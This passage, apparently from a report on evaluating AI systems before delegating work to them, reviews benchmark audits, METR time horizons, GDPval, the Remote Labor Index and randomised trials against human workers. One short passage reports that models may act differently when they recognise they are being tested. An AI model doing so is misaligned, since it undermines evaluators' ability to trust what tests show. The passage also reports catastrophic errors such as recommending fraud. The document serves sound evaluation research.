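OpenAI also found that many of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were faulty. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. Some tests required details that no one could infer from the description. In one task, the tests called a function named "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for work that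 the description didn't ask for. In one case, the description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

These errors lower scores, while contamination raises them. About 82 of the 138 tasks are faulty, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had not seen the answers could hardly have scored above 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. Near that limit, a higher score could therefore reflect a better model or one that had seen more of the answers.

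OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and in July 2026 it published an audit of that one too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks by examining their instructions, their tests and the models' attempts. AI agents then investigated those tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, classifying 200 (27.4% of the public tasks) as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and found 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. No one reviewed the tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

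The tasks had four kinds of fault: tests that were too strict, descriptions that left out requirements, descriptions that pointed to the wrong behaviour, and tests that checked too little, so that incomplete repairs could pass. The engineers judged the last of these to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the AI agents did so in 4.1%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be correct repairs, but the score does not distinguish them from lucky guesses, remembered answers and incomplete work.

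An insurer's test could have similar faults. An expert might rely on a policy document that is missing from the file the system receives, or grade a claim under rules that changed after the accident. The manager can find many of these faults by having a second expert review every claim marked wrong. Reviewing only those claims would bias the score upwards, because it would restore marks the system unfairly lost without removing any it unfairly gained. The second expert should therefore also review a random sample of the claims marked right.

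### A grader looser than the customer

A test with sound tasks can still measure the wrong thing if its grading rule accepts work that the people who will use it would reject. In March 2026, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* compared the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of software maintainers. PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes that a project's maintainers either merge into the code or send back. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, of which 265 had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers did not know whether an AI or a person had written each one.

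METR needed to know how strict the maintainers were, so it also gave them 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by this human rate, so a model with a 34% merge rate would score 50%. These adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the models' scores on the automatic tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests. Some only broke the project's style conventions, but others damaged other parts of the code or failed to fix the fault.

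METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise after comments. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems. The maintainers worked without some of their usual automatic checks and may have recognised old fixes written by humans. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be smaller for the models of late 2026. METR found some evidence that the maintainers' verdicts were improving more slowly than the test scores, but the difference was not statistically significant when METR included only the models that led the field when they were released.

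A much smaller gap would change the insurer's decision. If the grading rule checked only the payment, and customers successfully appealed another 5% of settlements because the letter gave the wrong reason, a test score of 92% would mean a real success rate of 87%. Delegation would then lose $4 a claim. Before trusting the rule, the manager can look for such a gap by mixing some of the system's settlements with settlements by staff and showing them to the people who handle appeals. An AI judge would be cheaper but may make the same mistakes as the system.

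A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. An entry in METR's *Notes* from November 2026 finds that recent models are getting better at telling tests of their conduct from tests of their abilities.

### Time horizons

A manager without a test may want to infer from general measures of AI ability whether a system can do the job. The best known is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes half the time. METR has people attempt most of its tasks to find out how long they take, then fits a curve for each model that relates task length to the chance of success. With *t* for the length of the task, *h* for the 50% time horizon and *k* for how steeply success declines as tasks get longer, the curve is

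*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the AI's working time, since AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than people. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its note on limitations puts the long-run doubling time at six to seven months, although horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after METR's first paper on the measure.

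A model with a 12-hour horizon would fail half of 12-hour tasks, so the horizon alone does not show that a firm can hand them over. If *k* were 1, to take an illustrative value, the model would reach the insurer's threshold of 88% only on tasks of up to about 1.6 hours, and 99% only on tasks of up to about 7 minutes. Estimates this far from the middle of the curve are weak. METR's curve has only two adjustable parameters, so better results on the hardest tasks can lower the estimate for the tasks a model finds easy.

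Individual horizons are also imprecise. Lee notes that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks and few were left that could show its limits. According to METR's Joel Becker, adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The measure is much better evidence about the pace of AI progress than about whether a particular model can do a particular job.

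Task length is also a poor guide to difficulty when tasks are short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while longer ones became steadily harder. An increase in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If a clerk needs 10 minutes for one claim and 20 for another, that difference may be of little use in predicting which one the system will get right.

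The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and results do not transfer reliably to other work. METR's note on limitations reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model must operate a computer by sight, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. On freelance software jobs, a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed. METR's tasks need little background knowledge, so a two-hour task represents two hours' work for a new hire rather than for someone who knows the project.

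The gap may be wide even in AI companies' own work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google reported for their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios depend on how Naam converted one kind of score into another, but only a very large error in the method would close the gap.

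METR's update of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, some of which require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If a firm's work needs judgement, progress in coding is weak evidence that AI can do that work, and the firm will have to pay people to grade its own test.

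### The cost of a private test

Most of the cost of a private test is expert time. A 500-claim test costs the insurer $50,000 for experts and $1,000 for the AI system. Longer tasks cost far more. METR pays the programmers who time its tasks at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, assuming someone with the right skills could spare a month. Running the tests also takes METR at least one to two weeks for each model, even though its tasks already exist, because the software breaks, tasks need repair and people have to review suspicious runs.

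Checking the tasks adds to the cost. To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and kept 500, at least 16% of which later proved faulty. AI agents can now do some of this checking. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, they found 200 broken tasks, while the engineers found 249. An insurer could therefore have an AI model screen its test claims first and use experts mainly for the suspicious ones. Experts would still need to check some of the others, since the agents found fewer broken tasks than the engineers did.

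Once the answers exist, retesting after an update costs only about $1,000. The test becomes less useful as the firm tunes its system against it, so the manager should replace some of the claims each time. Ganhotra proposes publishing every score with a record of how reviewers checked the tasks, which unstated requirements the tests impose and what the developer did to prevent leaks, along with a second score on the cleanest tasks. An insurer could keep the same kind of record for its own test and ask vendors for one when they quote a score.

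Some firms handle too few cases to build a good test. An insurer with 20 claims a month would need more than two years to collect 500, and by then both its policies and the model would probably have changed. It could share a test with other insurers that handle similar claims, or start with a small test and rely more on checks made while the system is in use.

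## Blind comparison with professionals' work

A held-out test works only where a grader has a right answer to compare with. Much professional work has no single right answer. Two good lawyers, for example, will draft different contracts from the same instructions. A firm can instead give the same brief to a person and an AI system and have an expert in the field judge both results. In a blind comparison, the expert doesn't know which result came from the AI, so the expert's opinion of AI is less likely to sway the verdict.

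The comparison also measures how well people do the work, which managers often just assume. The insurer's 88% threshold is based on the belief that staff settle 95% of claims correctly. If blind graders found that staff settled only 88% correctly, the threshold would fall to 81%.

### GDPval

OpenAI used this design for GDPval, a benchmark of office work that it released in September 2025. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they chose up to five occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on computers. The 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses, film editors and customer service representatives. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the professional's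 finished product. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn notes and screenshots into a formatted procedure for reservations.

The researchers had 220 of the tasks graded, five from each occupation. The professionals had spent an average of 404 minutes on each. Experts from the task's occupation saw the request and the files, ranked the unlabelled products and gave written reasons. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model.

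The main measure is the share of comparisons in which the AI's product beat or tied the professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 led the first results with 47.6%, and Patwardhan and colleagues put GPT-5 at 39.0% and the older GPT-4o at 12.5%. Their 2026 conference poster for *GDPval* puts the best model at roughly 74%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

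OpenAI's later announcements don't update this figure. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) instead uses a variant called GDPval-AA v2, which gives each model an Elo rating calculated from head-to-head contests. Claude Fable 5 was 266 points ahead of GPT-5.5. On the usual Elo scale, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, a grader would prefer Fable 5's work to GPT-5.5's about 82% of the time. The newest models have therefore probably moved further ahead of the professionals, but ratings that compare only models with each other can't show by how much.

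Counting ties as successes slightly overstates the AI's performance. If a fifth of comparisons were ties, a system exactly as good as the professionals would win or tie 60% of the time, so a 50% rate would not quite match them. For GDPval, the research group Epoch AI charts the share of outright wins by default and offers wins plus ties as an option.

### How well the blinding worked

GDPval removed model names from the files but left the style and content alone, so some graders may have guessed the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

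Appearance may also have swayed the graders. The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, suggested that neat formatting earned the models points even where the content was no better, and noted that Claude Opus 4.1 did far worse than people on plain text. This fits the researchers' own experiment, in which a prompt that made GPT-5 check its work more carefully, including how its pages looked, raised its win rate by five percentage points. Favoring work that looks good isn't always a bias, since a client who pays for a presentation cares about its looks, though an insurance customer cares more about the amount.

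The insurer could put both settlements into its standard letter template before anyone grades them. It could also ask graders to guess which settlement came from the AI. If they guessed right on more than about 60 of 100 pairs, the blinding probably failed.

Graders also disagree. On GDPval, two experts who judged the same product agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time. A firm that relies on one grader per case will therefore get a noisier result than it would expect from the number of cases.

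### How bad the losses were

Work that loses a comparison may be slightly weaker than the winner or dangerously wrong. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate the severity of GPT-5's losses. In about 29% of ratings, the experts judged the work unfit for use, including about 3% in which they judged it catastrophic, with mistakes like giving a patient the wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. In another 23%, they disagreed with the original grader and thought GPT-5's work was better. In the rest, they judged it acceptable but weaker than the professional's.

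GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so these ratings imply that at most about 18% of its products were unfit for use and about 2% were catastrophic. About 82% were probably usable, more than twice the share that won. A firm that needs only adequate work would therefore badly underestimate GPT-5 if it relied on the win rate. But an average over wins and losses doesn't show the catastrophic 2%, which could cost more than the system saves. The researchers rated only GPT-5's losses this way, so the results don't show how often the professionals' work was unfit.

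Applying the decision rule requires knowing what share of the AI's work and what share of the professionals' work is acceptable, which a ranking does not show. Graders can judge acceptability and rank the work in one sitting if they first mark each product as acceptable or not, note how serious any error is, and only then say which they prefer.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests whether a paying client would accept an AI system's work. The researchers bought samples of past work, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork. They kept 240 of 550 candidate projects, in fields such as architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. The projects had taken people a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, and had cost $144,000 in total.

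The AI system receives the original brief and input files. Three judges then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as fulfilling the brief at least as well. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

This comparison isn't blind, because the judges know that the freelancer's work is the reference. A judge who distrusts AI could therefore grade its work more harshly. The researchers also audited the AI work that judges had accepted, to remove wrong acceptances. Unless someone audits the rejections too, this can only lower the score. The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but they rejected nearly all the AI work, and two judges who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree 94% of the time.

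At launch in October 2025, the best system, an agent called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, equal to six projects. Judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. One system delivered an eight-second video when the client had ordered eight minutes.

By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best rate, 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. More resources may account for some of the increase. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the budget at launch as up to $30 per project, whereas Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised its drafts. The rate has probably risen since, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 59.3% for OpenAI's new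 model and 48.7% for Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional workflows.

### Why the scores are so far apart

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons but completed 6.3% of Remote Labor Index projects. The table shows how the two benchmarks differ.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical product | A document, spreadsheet or set of slides | A whole commissioned project, often visual or audio |
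| Average time for a person | 6.7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Instructions | Detailed request written for the benchmark | The client's original brief |
| Standard | Preferred to the professional's work, or tied | Acceptable to a reasonable client |
| Judge knows which is the AI's work | Not told | Yes |
| First best score | 47.6% (September 2025) | 2.5% (October 2025) |
| Best score in 2026 | 84.9% (April) | 15.8% (July) |

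The difference in standards can't explain the gap. Acceptable work is easier to produce than preferred work, as the ratings of GPT-5's losses show, so that difference alone should make GDPval's scores lower.

Task length doesn't explain the difference either. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, and METR's time horizons also assume that success falls as tasks get longer. But the Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index projects by how long they had taken people and found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game, but finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The AI systems therefore fail most of the short projects too, and a manager with varied work can't predict which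 parts an AI system can do from how long they take staff.

The context given in a request probably matters somewhat. GDPval's requests often say where to find the data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Patwardhan and colleagues tested GPT-5 on versions that left out such details and were 42% as long. It did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. But the Remote Labor Index also gives systems the information they need, using briefs and files that came from the freelancers who did the work and that the researchers checked were sufficient.

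Most of the gap seems to come from differences in the kind of work. The successes at launch were mainly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts, and the last two resemble GDPval's tasks. Models did badly when they had to operate design software and inspect the result by eye. Whole projects also give an AI system more chances to fail. If a project had five parts and the system did each one acceptably 85% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all five right only 44% of the time.

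A manager should therefore look for the benchmark tasks closest to the firm's own work and ignore the overall score. For the insurer, GDPval is closer because it covers customer service and finance. But it excludes tasks that need personal data, a company's own software or conversations with other people, and claims handling usually involves all three.

### Choosing experiments

Comparison with professionals can also isolate one skill within a job. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI systems choose experiments in AI research. The system under test decides what to try and draws conclusions, while a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, carries out each experiment. The coding agent is not told whether its instructions come from a person or a model. A program scores the final result, so no judge has to compare the work.

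The researchers recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each of eight tasks. They had the same coding agent as the models and the same limits of 40 hours of computing time on one graphics processor and 120 hours overall. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The best attempt on each task became the expert baseline.

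The main measure is the compute multiplier, the computing time the expert needed to reach a score divided by the time the model needed to reach the same score. The two rarely finish with the same score, so the researchers compare them at the lower of the two final scores. If the expert took all 40 hours to reach that score and the model reached it after 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about one thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts. Claude Fable 5.1's multiplier was about 1.7, but its interval includes 1, so it may be no better than the experts. Since December 2025, the best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration, so the models are mainly getting faster at reaching a given result.

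Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that give quick feedback and that a program can easily check. Models may be weaker on tasks with neither feature. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. When judging proposals, a model cannot run experiments that would let it correct a bad idea.

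### Which human to compare with

The three benchmarks compare AI with different people. GDPval uses one experienced professional per task, who wrote the request and so had no trouble interpreting it. TasteVal uses the best of two or more experts, which is a demanding standard because a system exactly as skilled as each of three experts would beat the best of them only a quarter of the time.

The Remote Labor Index uses finished work that its researchers had selected for quality, so the human success rate is 100% by construction. In practice, freelancers sometimes deliver work that is late or worse than these examples. METR avoided this problem in its coding study by having the maintainers judge human changes as well.

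The insurer should use its ordinary clerks on an ordinary working day. If it picks its best clerk, or gives the clerks more time and attention than usual, it will overestimate *q* and set the threshold too high.

### A comparison inside one company

A firm can often make such a comparison using work it already has. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 describes a test by Dan Shipper, chief executive of the company Every. Shipper had spent days on a fault in a newly launched app before bringing in one of the company's best engineers, who rewrote part of the system. He later gave the broken version to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to see whether they would produce the same kind of rewrite, and only GPT-5.5 did.

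The test used a real problem at the company and took little extra work, because the engineer's solution already existed. It is still weak evidence, because it covered only one fault, Shipper knew which solution was the engineer's, and OpenAI chose to publish the story in a product launch. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, so the result is also out of date.

A stronger version would use 50 or 100 old jobs, with the names removed, and graders who had not worked on them. The insurer could do this with archived settlements if it used the versions the clerks first issued, before any corrections on appeal.

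### What happens after delivery

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both end when the AI system hands over its work. Most jobs require further exchanges after the brief. For example, a designer asks what the client dislikes about the first draft, and a claims handler rings the customer about a missing receipt. Both benchmarks exclude work that depends on such exchanges, which could favour either people or AI systems. People may be better at noticing that a brief is ambiguous, but AI systems can ask questions too, and OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as asking them when the answer could change the result. A firm could test this by letting both an employee and the AI system send questions to a colleague who plays the customer.

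A product can also have faults that appear only when someone uses it. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom and submitted it. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. Anyone who judged only the picture would have missed the fault, and a builder would have discovered it later.

A blind comparison can't measure accountability, because it hides who did the work. A professional who signs off a settlement can explain it at an appeal six months later and may lose a licence or a job over a serious mistake. When the AI system settles the claim, the firm is still accountable for it, and someone on the staff must be able to reconstruct the reasons. That person's time belongs in *a*, the direct cost of delegation.

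### The cost in expert hours

GDPval's graders took 109 minutes on average the first time they judged a task, at an estimated cost of $86. If each of the 1,980 comparisons for one model took an hour and experts graded them separately, the grading would take almost 2,000 hours. The Remote Labor Index takes about 137 hours of judging per system, because its three judges spend only 11.4 minutes each on a project. That is enough time to reject an empty file, but Mazeika and colleagues expect judges to need more time and experience as the AI's work improves.

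The same grading time limits what a firm saves if experts continue to review everything the AI produces. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a professional who has the model try a task once, reviews the result and redoes the work if it isn't good enough. If *M* is the model's time, *R* the review time, *H* the time the professional needs to do the work alone and *w* the model's win rate, the expected time is

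*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task and a professional took 404, so the model was about 90 times as fast. With 109 minutes of review and a 61% chance of having to redo the work, the whole process takes about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as the professional alone. With GPT-5.5, whose work would not need redoing 84.9% of the time, and the same review time, it would take about 175 minutes. Even a model whose work never needed redoing would make the process at most 3.6 times as fast, unless the firm reviewed less of its work. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer always recognises bad work, and it leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake.

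Adding a blind comparison to a held-out test costs the insurer little, because experts have to establish the right outcomes for the test anyway. Having staff settle the same 100 claims costs another $3,000, and the experts need a few more minutes to grade each staff settlement.

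## Randomised trials against human workers

In a randomised trial, a firm uses the AI system on live work, randomly assigns it to some cases or workers, and compares their outcomes with those of the others. The trial can show whether customers accept a settlement from an AI system, whether they complain a week later, and how clerks change their habits when they have an AI system to supervise. Held-out tests and blind comparisons can't show these effects because they end when the work is finished.

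Assigning the work at random is better than assigning it by judgement. If team leaders at the insurer picked claims for the AI system, they would probably send it the easy ones, and it could look better than the staff while being worse at the job. Random assignment tends to balance easy and hard claims between the two groups, along with differences that nobody recorded. If the trial is large enough, any remaining gap in outcomes is probably due to the AI system.

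The manager can randomise either claims or clerks. Randomising claims is more precise, because the firm has many more of them. But if the same clerks supervise the AI system and settle other claims by hand, the system may change how they do both, perhaps by leaving them more time for difficult cases. Randomising clerks captures that effect but needs a longer trial. Both designs can use outcomes that the firm already records, such as appeals, although few customers appeal against a payment that is too high.

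### How large a shortfall to accept

Many trials test for an improvement, but a firm may accept slightly worse work from a much cheaper system. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new option is worse than the old one by no more than a margin fixed beforehand. The new option passes if the confidence interval for the difference rules out a shortfall larger than that margin. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a trial with 50 claims in each group would miss a drop in accuracy from 95% to 85% more often than not.

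The decision rule gives the insurer its margin, which is the gap between the staff's success rate and the threshold for delegation:

*m* = (*h* − *a*)/*L*

This comes to 7 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of passing with a 95% confidence interval, the trial needs about

*n* = 7.85 × (*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)) / (*m* − (*q* − *p*))²

claims in each group. If the system is as accurate as the staff, at 95%, that is about 150 claims. If its true rate is 92%, it is about 600, because the system has only four points to spare.

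*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) used a non-inferiority design to compare an AI sales agent called Javo with the live-chat staff it would replace. From May to September 2026, 20 websites, mostly selling hotel stays, holiday rentals and furniture, randomly assigned some visitors to Javo and others to their own staff. The 59 staff kept their usual tools, scripts and hours. Javo introduced itself as an AI. Among visitors who started a chat, 11.26% bought or booked after talking to Javo and 11.20% after talking to a person, a relative difference of +0.5% (interval −5.0% to +6.0%). Customers rated the two almost equally. A chat cost $0.06 with Javo and $3.40 with a person.

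Tannenbaum planned a margin of 10%, reasoning that a site would give up as much as a tenth of its sales for a much cheaper chat. A 10% shortfall means 1.12 fewer sales for every 100 chats, while those chats cost $334 less. Under the decision rule, the site comes out ahead only if it earns less than about $300 on each sale. That is probably true of a shop selling skincare, but perhaps not of a resort selling two-week stays, so one margin can't suit all 20 sites.

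The paper then reports its result against a margin of 7%, and its list of deviations from the plan omits the change. Javo passes under either margin. But researchers have to set the margin before seeing the data, because changing it afterwards can make a poor result pass.

More serious weaknesses are that Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo and that the study had no public registration or independent statistical review. The comparison also covers only people who started a chat, and Javo may have attracted different people than the human workers did. Across the whole experiment, 8.1% of visitors offered Javo sent a message, against 5.8% of those offered a person, although the two figures cover different sites and hours. Tannenbaum planned to calculate how far this could distort the result but reports no figure. The result still differs strikingly from that of a 2019 experiment the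 paper cites, in which Luo and colleagues found that chatbots sold as well as proficient workers, but sold about 80% less when they disclosed at the start that they were bots.

### Margins in breast cancer screening

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the system scored each mammogram for risk, sent low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. In ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), Gommers says that the method still needs at least one human reader and that the study does not support replacing health professionals.

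The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. The margin allowed a rate up to 20% higher with AI, or about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened. Doctors found 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88. The confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, or from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The AI method passed because the upper end was below the 20% margin.

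With the same ratio of 0.88, the trial would have needed about 300,000 women to pass a stricter margin of 5%. Even with the 20% margin, a trial of this size would have had less than a one in four chance of passing if the two methods had been equally good.

*Sensitivity*, the share of cancers that screening detects, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not otherwise have been found within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some may never have caused harm, and only later screening rounds can show the balance between the two. The AI method also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

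Evidence on replacing a radiologist comes from paired studies, in which people and AI read the same mammograms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviews ScreenTrustCAD, in which replacing one of two radiologists with AI gave 1.04 times the cancer detection rate (interval 1.00 to 1.09). AI alone reached 0.98 times the rate (0.93 to 1.04). Reading the same images both ways removes chance differences between groups of women, which helps explain the narrow intervals. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which compared Google's system with human readers on 115,973 British mammograms, could use a 5% margin. That margin applied to sensitivity and specificity, so it is not directly comparable with a margin for interval cancers. Paired studies can't show what happens to patients when doctors act on the AI's reading,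 which the Swedish trial measured.

### Work that depends on someone else's cooperation

The performance of AI systems that talk to people depends on how those people respond, and trials of two such systems had opposite results. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested a voice agent that replaced human recruiters as job interviewers. A recruitment firm was hiring entry-level customer service workers in the Philippines for 43 client accounts. It randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, the AI, or a choice between the two. Recruiters made the hiring decisions after reviewing each interview and a test of language and analytical skills. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, reports that the direct comparison between AI and human interviewers covered 53,660 applications.

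Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of the applicants interviewed by the AI and 8.70% of those interviewed by people, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. The firm's recruiters had forecast the opposite, so experienced staff, like AI systems, can be poor judges of what AI can do.

The recruiters may have made some of the extra offers out of leniency, because they knew which interviews the AI had led, and the only human interviews they reviewed were their own. But if they had simply lowered their standards for the AI group, the workers hired from it should have been worse. Instead, among applicants who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6% more likely to be employed a month later. The 2026 version of Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* also reports no decline in the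 productivity of the workers hired.

When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI. Of the applicants the AI interviewed, 5% ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical trouble in 7% of interviews. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews. That time adds to the direct cost *a*.

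AI did worse than people at debt collection. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese consumer lender that uses people and an AI voice system to call borrowers who have missed a payment. Each month, the lender randomly selects a tenth of the larger debts owed by borrowers who are late for the second time. People call half of these borrowers from the start. The AI calls the other half until the fifth day after the missed payment, and people take over on the sixth.

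By the fifth day, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than the human callers. The gap narrowed to 0.8 points by day 30, after people had taken over, but barely narrowed after that. A year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid about 1% less. They were also one to two percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments, which a 30-day trial would have missed.

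In another part of the business, the AI replaced people almost completely. The lender leaves debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) to the AI and passes larger ones to people by the sixth day. Choi and colleagues compared debts just below this limit with debts just above it. Borrowers who owe 295 yuan should be much like those who owe 305, although they weren't randomly assigned. The AI was up to nine points behind people about a month after the missed payment and about five points behind after a year. After subtracting salaries, the researchers found that the AI matched people on small debts but was less cost-effective on larger ones.

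The AI was far less capable than the voice agents of 2026. The lender introduced it in 2018, its voice was easy to recognise as synthetic, and its script sorted borrowers' replies into seven categories. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence about current systems. However, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise the AI that they would pay, and more likely to break the promises they did make. This is a likely cause of the gap that may still apply to current systems.

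An upgrade to this AI also shows why a trial should measure the whole process. The upgraded version collected about three percentage points more in the first five days. Human callers collected about three points less on the sixth day, because the AI had left them the harder cases, so the total hardly changed. A firm that counted only the AI's collections would have overestimated the benefit of the upgrade.

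### AI under human supervision

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao. An AI system conducted routine customer service chats on its own while a worker watched and could take over. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise these chats and handle all other chats themselves, and 345 workers to handle every chat without the system. The trial ran for 17 days in August 2024, after two weeks of measurement without AI, and the data cover 680,676 chats.

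That number overstates the amount of evidence about AI. Only 5.8% of the chats were routine enough for the system, and it handled 11,069 chats, less than 2% of the total.

| Chats | Average length | Customer rating (out of 5) | Customer returned with the same problem within seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2% shorter | No significant change | No significant change |
| Routine, open to AI | 16.8% shorter | 0.41 lower | No significant change |
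| All others, handled by people | 1.8% shorter | 0.09 higher | No significant change |

The AI made customers less happy with routine chats, but workers who had the AI did slightly better on the chats they handled themselves. They switched away from those chats less often, apparently because the AI had taken over some of their load. Alibaba randomised workers, so the trial could measure this benefit, which a test of the AI's own chats would have missed.

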